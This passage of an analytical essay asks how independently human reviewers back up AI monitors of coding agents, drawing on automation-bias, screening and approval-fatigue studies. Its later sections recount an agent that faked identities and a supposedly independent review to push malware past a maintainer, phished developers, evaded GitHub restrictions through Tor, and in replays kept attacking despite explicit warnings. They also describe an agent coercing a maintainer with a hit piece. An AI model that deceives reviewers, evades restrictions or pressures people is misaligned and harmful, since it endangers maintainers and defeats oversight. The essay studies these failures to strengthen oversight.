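Xu and colleagues tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They showed 46 people the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, and compared their accuracy with that of people who saw no suggestions. On the 122 test questions, the suggestions raised individual accuracy from 28% to 38%. The improvement came mainly from the 46 questions the model answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. On the 76 questions it answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose from 19% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

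When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, compared with 77% when it was right. But this does not mean that the suggestions turned 61% of good answers into bad ones. Most people would have got these questions wrong without help. Those who adopted a suggestion were even right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. (Those who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time.)

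The experiment therefore shows that people relied heavily on the model, but not that they did worse overall on the questions it got wrong. However, on 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people using them answered incorrectly, although most people without suggestions had answered correctly. Eight of the 15 were factual questions. People without suggestions had caught some of the model's factual errors by searching the web, and a plausible suggested answer may have made a search seem unnecessary.

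There were also 18 questions that most people answered correctly even though both suggestions were wrong. Xu and colleagues noticed that in many of these cases one of the suggestions was nearly right, which made it easy to correct. They think people use a suggestion well when it makes the answer easier to verify, and badly when it lets them avoid tedious work. Reviewing a long pull request is tedious, so reviewers will likely be tempted to rely on the monitor's summary.

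### When an AI assistant helps with the review

A reviewer can lose independence without seeing the monitor's verdict. Suppose the merge reviewer pastes the login change into a chat assistant and asks whether it looks safe. If the assistant has the same base model as the monitors, it may miss the fault for the same reason they did. The company will record a human approval, even though a third monitor built on the same base model has in effect made the decision.

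Suppose a reviewer would catch 40% of the faults that the monitors missed, and an AI assistant would catch 10%. If the reviewer reads half the changes and leaves the rest to the assistant, the catch rate on those faults falls to 25%. If the monitors are compromised and the assistant is compromised in the same way, the assistant catches none and the rate falls to 20%. The company won't see this decline unless it knows how its reviewers work.

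An assistant can also weaken a review by deciding what the person looks at. In another part of their experiment, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller tasks, answer those it had high confidence in, pass the rest to people, and then combine the answers. This worked well for some long reading passages, but it got none right of the 17 transcripts in which an AI system might have been deceiving someone. The model alone had been right about 14 of them, and most people had been right about nine without help.

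The model had split the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into tasks, but never created one for deciding whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. It also passed almost nothing to people on these transcripts. A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the combined answers probably did not address the question. A real company would notice such a complete failure, but it might not notice when a summary accurately lists what a pull request changes and leaves out what happens to old sessions after a password reset.

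Older evidence suggests that people who work through an assistant take on its weaknesses. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh gave programmers several security-related tasks. Those with access to an assistant built on an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Current models write much better code, and the participants were writing rather than reviewing, so the study is weak evidence about today's error rates. The misplaced confidence is more worrying for a review process, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

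Academic peer review shows how common this kind of delegation can become. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified or written between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that models had fully written about 21% of the reviews for one large AI conference. These estimates depend on imperfect detectors, and a reviewer may form their own judgement before asking a model to write it up.

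Even so, these figures weaken the argument in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that the errors of many human reviewers partly cancel out. If models write 21% of reviews and those reviews are distributed at random, a paper with four reviewers has about a 20% chance of receiving at least two model-written reviews. The errors in those reviews may well be correlated, even though different people submitted them.

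### Trials in which AI support helped

People still have reason to work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

The largest test in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI system scored each examination for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and helped them find suspicious areas.

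*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a rough measure of what screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives their rate as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. We can calculate from these rates that screening caught about 80% of cancers with AI and about 74% without.

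A German study of 463,094 women, which did not use random assignment, also found a higher cancer detection rate with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

These results are much better than the older marking programs achieved, and the total number of cancers caught is what matters to patients. But that total can rise even if readers catch fewer of the cancers the AI misses. Suppose an AI system flags 90% of cancers. Without it, readers catch 77% of the cancers it would have flagged and 46% of the rest, or about 74% overall. With it, they catch 87% of the flagged cancers and about 80% overall, but their catch rate on the rest falls by more than half, to 21%. I took the 46% and 21% from the 2004 study and chose the other figures to match MASAI's totals.

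I don't know whether anything like this happened in MASAI, and its overall detection rates can't show whether it did. In this example, a gain of about three points on flagged cancers is enough to offset a loss of 25 points on the others, because flagged cancers are nine times as common. That trade-off is good in a hospital, where cancers don't adapt to evade the AI, but poor in a review pipeline if an attacker can keep sending changes that the monitors don't flag.

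People also sometimes rely on AI too little. De Vries, Dzindolet and their colleagues found that trust in an automated aid can drop sharply once people notice its mistakes. On 20 low-confidence questions in Xu's experiment, one of the two suggestions was right, but most people still chose something else. Some seemed to have made up their minds before considering the suggestions.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between what they could see and what the AI system had already taken into account, so they treated agreement with it as stronger evidence than it was. A merge reviewer could make the same mistake when they find nothing wrong and see that the monitor found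 nothing either.

### The same reader in two arrangements

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that MASAI and another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI in quite different ways. In MASAI, radiologists read examinations with the AI system's help. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI system's result. If the AI system's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination did better than the usual double reading.

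If the AI system scored a cancer as low-risk in ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists would still examine it without knowing the score. In MASAI, where about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, probably only one radiologist would examine it, and that radiologist would see the low score. The AI system's mistake would therefore reduce human checking of a case that needed it, even if the radiologist ignored the system's advice. Many companies plan to save reviewers' time in a similar way, by sending them only the changes that a monitor flags as risky.

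Independence is a property of the arrangement rather than the person, since the same radiologist could be a much more independent check in one arrangement than in the other. A company that tests its engineers on planted faults without showing them the monitor's comments will learn how well they review alone. To learn how much they add to the monitors, it has to plant faults that the monitors miss and let the engineers review them with the comments, summaries and assistants they usually have.

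## How often do people catch a rare dangerous action?

Researchers can directly measure how closely people watch an AI agent by planting a dangerous action and counting how many people stop it. Anthropic did this before making auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

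The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but a change in the mix of reviewers could explain part of it. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the responses to later prompts. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make each swap.

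### What the person added to the machine

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The figures in the next few paragraphs are calculated from these counts; Anthropic did not publish them. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of the ones it allowed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 allowed commands instead of six. If we treat each session as a separate trial, a shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. Combining the tester's decision with auto mode's raises the share of dangerous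 commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The coincident-failure ratio is about 1.10, because both missed the same 110 commands and independence predicts about 100. The testers missed so much that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 even with complete overlap, so a value near 1 is weak evidence of independence, and the catch rate on missed cases is a better guide. In the earlier illustration with three monitors of one lineage, a person had to catch about 8.1% of the missed actions to add more protection than a fourth monitor. The testers caught only 5.2%, but with just six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

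People probably did worse on the commands auto mode missed because some commands were harder for both people and auto mode to recognise as dangerous, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty. Fatigue does not explain the result, because auto mode missed no more commands late in a session than early.

We can also estimate roughly how much full attention would help. Suppose testers read only some of their prompts, and whether they read one does not depend on what it contains. Inattention then lowers both catch rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them (5.2 to 14.6, or 0.35) would be the same for an attentive person. Someone who read every prompt and recognised every dangerous command that auto mode blocks would still recognise only about 35% of the dangerous commands it allows. That person and auto mode together would catch about 93% of dangerous commands. Six catches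 are too few for a precise estimate, and the 35% could really be as low as a sixth or as high as three-quarters. Still, attention alone probably would not remove the overlap between what people miss and what auto mode misses.

### Testers, owners and compromised monitors

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. An engineer with a real database at stake might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

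The paid testers were also working on invented projects, so unlike most users, they had no intentions of their own to compare the agent's actions with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the same automated check, suggests that this matters. Anthropic tried the check on 52 real actions, mostly cases where the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, may not mean that the agent can overwrite the code's history, and would know this when reviewing the action. Anthropic also acknowledges that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

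Anthropic was testing its own product and published the study in the announcement that made the product the default. It did not publish the commands or report how often testers refused harmless prompts. If the testers refused prompts at the 3% rate of ordinary Claude Code users, they would have blocked three or four of the 116 commands even without noticing any danger, so the six catches may overstate how often they noticed it.

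The study also covers only ordinary misses, not those of a compromised monitor. A compromised monitor might pass commands that it would normally block, and the testers caught 14.6% of such commands, nearly three times their rate on auto mode's real misses. A human reviewer may therefore help more against a compromised monitor than the rise from 89.0% to 89.6% suggests, unless the attacker also makes the command look harmless.

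Anthropic's second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

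These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions of each type. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm, at 7.2 per 10,000 sessions compared with 6.3 for manual mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grader was itself a model, so it may have overlooked the same harm that auto mode did, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The production figures are consistent with the tester study, but they are weak evidence on their own.

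### Approving without reading

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. The low rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that people approve them without reading, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands and a careful reader might reject 3% too. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

But the two requests give people very different amounts of information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file edits give the user the most, while the typical approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user can't tell what that code is from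 the prompt, however carefully they read it.

Many people stop looking at approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts did not show what the command would do to files. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

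Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Awareness of the danger apparently does not ensure close review, although it may also be that people who let agents do more see more incidents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, which may be worse than they admit.

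Approval records are hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Approving for these reasons also weakens the test that AWS recommends before an operation moves to after-the-fact review. If people approve everything, their decisions will always match the agent's recommendations, so only the outcomes can reveal a problem. If harmful actions are rare, a bad outcome may take a long time to appear.

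### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the problem for two decades in visual search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

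*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in professionals, including trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards. The effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

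Rarity could cause misses in at least two ways, with different consequences for a reviewer backing up a monitor. People may demand stronger evidence before they report a target, because they have learned that there usually isn't one. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect in these terms. It should cause the most misses on borderline cases, which are also likely to be hard for a monitor. People's minds may also wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Misses caused by lapses of attention should be roughly independent of the monitor's.

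A decline in vigilance, meaning that people detect less the longer they watch, would add to either. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study looks like such a decline.

Rarity probably doesn't fully explain the testers' result, though. Wolfe's participants still found 70% of the rarest targets, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, while the testers were trying to complete a coding task that each prompt interrupted.

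People do much better when bad actions are common and the prompts are easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language. The 34 people who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. The 59.6% figure probably understates their attention, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 30 of the 34 allowed. They blocked 68% of the other six.

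But making bad actions more common among the prompts did not help in Yan's experiment. For another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, which left ten prompts, seven of them for actions beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions beyond the task, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The simulation lasted about eleven minutes and nobody's money was at stake, so it is weak evidence about fatigue. It suggests that showing people fewer prompts is not enough by itself.

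### Paying people to watch a reliable machine

A reviewer who is able to find faults may do so only if it is worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping such a reviewer careful becomes more expensive as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their "human-AI contracting paradox", the pay needed rises sharply when errors are rare, because the reviewer spends effort on output that is almost always correct.

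Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI's output is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer making a given effort corrects the error with probability q, the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q). Effort can therefore raise that probability by at most p. If the company pays only for right outputs, the reviewer's reward for effort shrinks along with p.

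For example, suppose that reading a change carefully costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches 80% of faults, while skimming catches none. The company pays a bonus for every change that turns out to be sound. If 10% of changes are faulty, careful reading raises the chance of earning the bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $62.50 per change for careful reading to be worth the effort. That minimum rises to $625 if 1% of changes are faulty, and to $6,250 if 0.1% are.

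Yin and colleagues show that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes can slow the growth, but any scheme based only on accuracy becomes unlimited in cost as p approaches zero. Checking a random sample of the reviewer's work does not escape the problem. (Planting known errors does, because the company then controls how often the reviewer has something to find.)

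Good monitors make this harder. If 1% of an agent's changes are faulty and the monitors stop 90% of those, only about 0.1% of the changes that reach the reviewer are faulty. The bonus then has to be ten times as large as without the monitors. Because of the low-prevalence effect, screening changes with a monitor first may also lower the reviewer's catch rate, even if the reviewer never sees the monitor's verdict. Reliability calculations that treat the reviewer's miss rate as fixed leave this out.

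The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that the company cannot observe how hard they work. But many engineers take pride in their work, and they may have to repair whatever they let through. Knowledge at Wharton argues in its summary that professional norms are not enough when AI rarely fails, but the mathematics does not establish that claim about people's motives. Laboratory evidence suggests that rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the experimenters rewarded targets unequally rather than equally, but a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did.

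### Losing the skill to check

Even a motivated, attentive reviewer will miss a fault they no longer know how to recognise. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents. The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is currently doing, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. An engineer who now rarely writes login code, for example, might take longer to remember that old sessions can survive a password change.

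The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could account for some of the drop.

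A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

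The Norwegian trial was larger and the researchers planned it in advance, so I give it somewhat more weight, but it doesn't settle the matter. AI had not improved the experienced endoscopists' results while they were using it, which may mean that they relied on it too little to lose any skill. Some of the less experienced endoscopists performed only a handful of procedures in the last phase. Neither study followed anyone through years of daily use, which engineers who work with coding agents now face.

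*The Institutional Window* (2026) models what it would take to prevent a decline. In the model, people gain skill from cases that they work on themselves and where the AI fails, and lose skill on cases that they leave to the AI. The share of cases that they must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If people learn and forget at the same rate, they must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. At that point there is little reason to have the AI. The result depends on the assumption that people learn less from confirming a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure. That seems plausible, but the exact percentages are only as good as the learning and forgetting rates put into the formula.

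### Reliability estimates that assume a good reviewer

Companies often decide whether to deploy an agent by estimating how reliable the agent and its reviewers will be together, and the estimate needs a figure for how well the reviewers do. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much can depend on it. They gave 16 AI systems 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence. Under the policies they tested, the company accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a clinician:

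reliability = share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × human success rate

No clinician reviewed these cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, and they state that their results are conditional on this. Because the systems were also never more than 90% accurate on the verdicts accepted without review, no policy could be more than 90% reliable.

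When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed success rate to 80% without changing the AI systems, the average share of cases sent to people rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Among policies that still left some cases to the AI, the highest reliability was 77.5%, compared with at least 85% under the original assumption.

The tester study does not refute the 90% figure, because a clinician reviewing an uncertain verdict is much more likely to catch an error than a programmer answering an approval prompt. The clinician knows the case is doubtful. For Claude Sonnet 5, one of the 16 systems, the published figures also imply that roughly half of the verdicts sent for review were wrong, so the clinician would see errors often.

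A 90% catch rate is far too high an estimate for approval prompts, though. Auto mode misses 11% of dangerous commands. If a person caught 90% of those, only 1.1% of dangerous commands would get past both, but in Anthropic's study 10.4% did.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest human success rate at which each system would still meet a given target. For a target of 76% reliability, this minimum ranges from 66% for GPT-5.5 to 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The range excludes one system that failed to qualify and another that qualified only by sending every case to a person. A company that has measured its reviewers' success rate can compare it with the minimum for its system.

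## Can reviewers be tricked or pressured into approving?

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study appeared as permission prompts, and nobody vouched for them or complained when a tester refused. A human attacker can do both, and so can an AI agent determined to finish its task. In July 2026, an agent tried this on the maintainer of a small open-source project, and a student with no role in the project was the first to object.

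### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

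We can't infer from these counts how often the public versions of the models would do the same, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Gooding adds in *UK Cyber Test* that in the two most serious runs, the agent's prompt mistakenly described the intended way into the network as off limits.

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words from the test's fictional setting, and coincidental matches led it to a real network-scanning program called myNetwork. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would install the program's next update. It then opened a GitHub account under a false name and submitted a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden code for downloading malware.

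At first, the maintainer saw a small fix from a new contributor, who wrote that it was ready to merge. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, also saw the change and publicly warned that it contained malware.

The agent denied it. It used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to write that she had read the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank her for the "independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent was faking independence, which is the main benefit of a second reviewer.

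The agent also wrote to the maintainer and another developer under invented names. It sent five file transfers, two with malicious files, and used the other three to urge the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. These checks confirmed his suspicion. The agent then rewrote the history of its pull request and claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the maintainer closed the request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained malware.

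AISI learned of this separately. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network the agent had used to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

### How much the case says about human vigilance

UK AISI concluded that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". This description is fair, but it supports human reviewers less strongly than it seems to.

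AISI's short account credits a maintainer with catching the malicious code, but according to the fuller accounts, Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer acted on it. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they would have merged the change without the warning. In the example pipeline, no stranger could raise the alarm as Demir did, because strangers can't read a company's private pull requests. Catching malicious code would depend entirely on the assigned reviewer.

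No AI monitor was checking the agent's actions in time to block them, so the incident also doesn't show a person catching something that AI monitors had missed. A monitor might well have noticed the plan. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to continue at one point, stating that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. It recognised the plan even though it comes from the same developer as Mythos 5.

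After Demir became suspicious, a model from the same family as the attacker helped him confirm that he was right. A company that kept human reviewers but gave them no AI tools would be leaving out part of what worked here.

### Would other agents try it?

In October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the agent's behaviour. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

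AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarting the run from just before the attack with a simulated internet. They edited the notes the agent had carried over from its earlier work to make it increasingly plain that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 trials.

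They also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four edits in the notes, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So the model could carry out an attack while working that it would condemn if asked about it. This is mildly encouraging for monitors that share a base model with the agent, since a monitor is also asked to judge the agent's actions.

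But when given fewer facts, Mythos 5 tended to insist that the maintainer was an invented character. In 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although plenty of human developers keep one. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. Demir saw only the code and the comments, so the model's reasoning could not mislead him. A company could protect a monitor in the same way by withholding the agent's reasoning, but the monitor would then miss any signs of misbehaviour in that reasoning.

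Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7–8%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results.

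The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may not mean that those models are safer. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the lower rates.

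When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the stated reason was usually practical, such as failing to create an account. A coding agent inside a company already has an account, a plausible reason to submit code and a reviewer who expects to hear from it.

### Pressure on maintainers

Two years earlier, an attack on another open-source project had got much further. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and for years a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained it more or less alone. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project. He gave Jia Tan more and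 more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. (The complaining accounts look like part of the same operation, though nobody has proved it.)

In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had spread beyond the test versions of most major Linux distributions.

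The pressure on Collin made the attacker the reviewer, rather than getting a bad change past an existing one. A company that requires human approval is vulnerable to the same attack if someone can talk their way into the group that approves changes.

Freund found the backdoor in XZ Utils because he was looking at how a program ran. He wasn't reviewing the project, and anyone who was would have been reading its code. A fixed test that timed logins could have caught the same half-second delay, but only if someone had already decided that a delay that small mattered.

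Other people had come close to finding the backdoor. A Fedora developer later wrote that he had worked with Jia Tan for weeks to get the new version into Fedora, and had helped to fix memory errors that turned out to come from the backdoor. He had accepted an innocent explanation for the errors from Jia Tan, a colleague he trusted.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a pull request from an autonomous AI agent because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, but he did not change his decision. Anthropic (2026) describes the article as a "hit piece" meant to coerce him into reversing it.

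Shambaugh had not caught a dangerous change, so his case is not evidence about whether reviewers can detect one. It shows that refusing an agent can now lead to personal harm, and that an agent can cause this harm with very little effort. The fact that he stood firm is only weak evidence that other maintainers would. Collin's case suggests that someone who is tired and working alone may give in, and when a reviewer approves a change to avoid a quarrel, there is no public record that this happened.

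### How often deception works

The closest thing to a measured success rate comes from phishing, where attackers send messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) summarises an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an AI system researched its targets online and wrote to them automatically. Its messages had a click rate of 54%, about the same as messages written by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%.

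The experiment had only 101 participants, split among four kinds of message. With about 25 people per group, the true rate for the AI system could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%, but the gap between 54% and 12% is still too large to be explained by chance. AI also exceeded expectations quickly. When Lohn and Jackson modelled its effect on phishing in 2022, it matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under their most optimistic assumptions about its abilities.

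In a more recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails based on a target's social media posts, and another group rated ordinary phishing emails. The AI-written emails were rated somewhat more realistic (4.17 against 3.77 on average). The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (correlation −0.49). But these people had been asked to judge the emails, which presumably made them more careful than people clearing an inbox.

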